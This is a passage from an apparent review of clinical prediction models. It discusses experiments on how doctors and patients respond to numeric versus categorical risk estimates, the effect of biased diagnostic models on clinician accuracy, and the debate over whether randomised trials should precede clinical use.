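In most of these trials, staff did not have to interpret a number. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) asked 51 cancer doctors to estimate the life expectancy of three fictional patients with advanced lung cancer. The doctors then saw a prediction from an imaginary algorithm and could revise their estimates. Depending on the version, the prediction was a range such as 18 to 24 months, a category such as "poor prognosis" compared with the doctor's other patients, or both.

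At first, 55% of the estimates were accurate, or within a third of the reference value. Seeing the range raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, and seeing the range with the category raised it by 33. The category alone raised it by 2 points, with a 95% interval from −11 to +15. The doctors recommended palliative care and conversations about future care roughly as often as before, whichever information they saw.

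Parikh and colleagues centred each range on the reference value, which makes the large gain less impressive. For a patient with a reference value of 21 months, any answer from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, so a doctor who copied any number from the range would be scored as accurate. The experiment shows that doctors adopt a number more readily than a category, but they might have adopted a wrong number just as readily.

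Jabbour and colleagues tested that possibility in a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably good model that scored the likelihood of each diagnosis raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A deliberately biased model, such as one that gave everyone over a certain age a high score for pneumonia, lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce this drop.

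Interactive displays might help doctors to question a prediction, but the evidence is thin. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which facts influenced it. In early interviews, clinicians had rejected a single static score because it didn't show how the illness had developed. When 16 clinicians tried the system, they became more confident, but their accuracy was about the same as without it. This is a mixed result at best, although such a small study could easily miss a modest improvement in accuracy.

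### How patients read a risk

Patients tend to overestimate risks described in words. In 2004, Knapp and colleagues told 120 heart patients about the side effects of a statin, either in words or in numbers. Patients told that constipation was "common" put their chance of getting it at 34% on average. Those told the actual figure, 2.5%, put it at 8%, which was still too high but much closer. A percentage helps in this way only if it is right, whereas a category can be useful even if the model is poorly calibrated.

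Adding an interval to a risk estimate can worry people as well as inform them, and the format matters. Han and colleagues (2011) gave 240 adults an imaginary personal risk of bowel cancer, either as a single figure or with an interval. The interval made people more worried, especially when they read it as text rather than saw it as a picture, and when they were not optimistic by nature. In a second experiment with improved designs, text and pictures had similar effects.

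*From microscopy to antimicrobial decisions* (2026) recommends giving doctors who suspect sepsis a high, medium or low category, a probability and a clear "not sure" flag. Parikh and colleagues' results are consistent with showing a category alongside a number, but neither source tested the flag. The flag would be useful if it appeared when a patient differed from those in the validation study, because an ordinary interval can be misleadingly narrow for such patients.

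### Should a trial come first?

Some researchers want a randomised trial before doctors use a probability to guide treatment. They cite REVEAL-HF as evidence that a risk estimate can reach the right doctor without changing anything. Cardiovascular risk scores are another example. Karmali and colleagues' 2017 Cochrane review pooled trials that compared care with and without a score. In the three trials that counted cardiovascular events, with about 99,000 people, 5.4% of people had an event with a score and 5.3% without.

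They also argue that monitoring can miss harm. The imaginary radiotherapy hospital could recalibrate its model perfectly and still let patients die for lack of treatment. Published studies rarely address this. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) found that most of the studies it reviewed measured how well models ranked past patients but did not test the models' effect on care or outcomes.

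Others accept a well-validated model with continued monitoring, because trials are slow and large. A trial needs about 24,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths like the one in Taiwan, from 4.3% to 3.6%. By the time it ends, the company may have replaced the model, as Epic did four years after releasing its first sepsis model. A trial also tests only one threshold and one way of responding, and another hospital may use different ones. Doctors have to make decisions in the meantime, and their unaided estimates have rarely been tested in a trial either.

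Their best argument concerns treatments that trials have already tested. If trials show that statins reduce heart attacks by about a quarter at many levels of risk, a doctor can use a calibrated risk to estimate how much a patient stands to gain. On this view, the Cochrane result reflects how doctors and patients used the scores more than the numbers themselves. The scores did lead to more prescribing, with 15.7% of people starting or increasing a cholesterol-lowering drug, compared with 10.7% without a score. Statins take years to prevent many heart attacks, so short trials could miss the benefit.

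This argument is persuasive for statins but weak for decisions such as admitting a patient to intensive care or withdrawing life support, where no trial has shown how the benefit of treatment varies with predicted risk. A mistake in these decisions can be fatal within days, and the death may seem to confirm the model's prediction. The demand for a trial is strongest for these decisions, although randomising the treatment may be unethical.

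Hospitals can run a trial during ordinary care, as the CONCERN researchers did when they randomised whole hospital units. A hospital with 20 wards that can train two a month will take ten months to introduce any new system. If it randomises the order in which wards get the system, it can compare patients on wards that already have it with patients on wards still waiting, at little extra cost.
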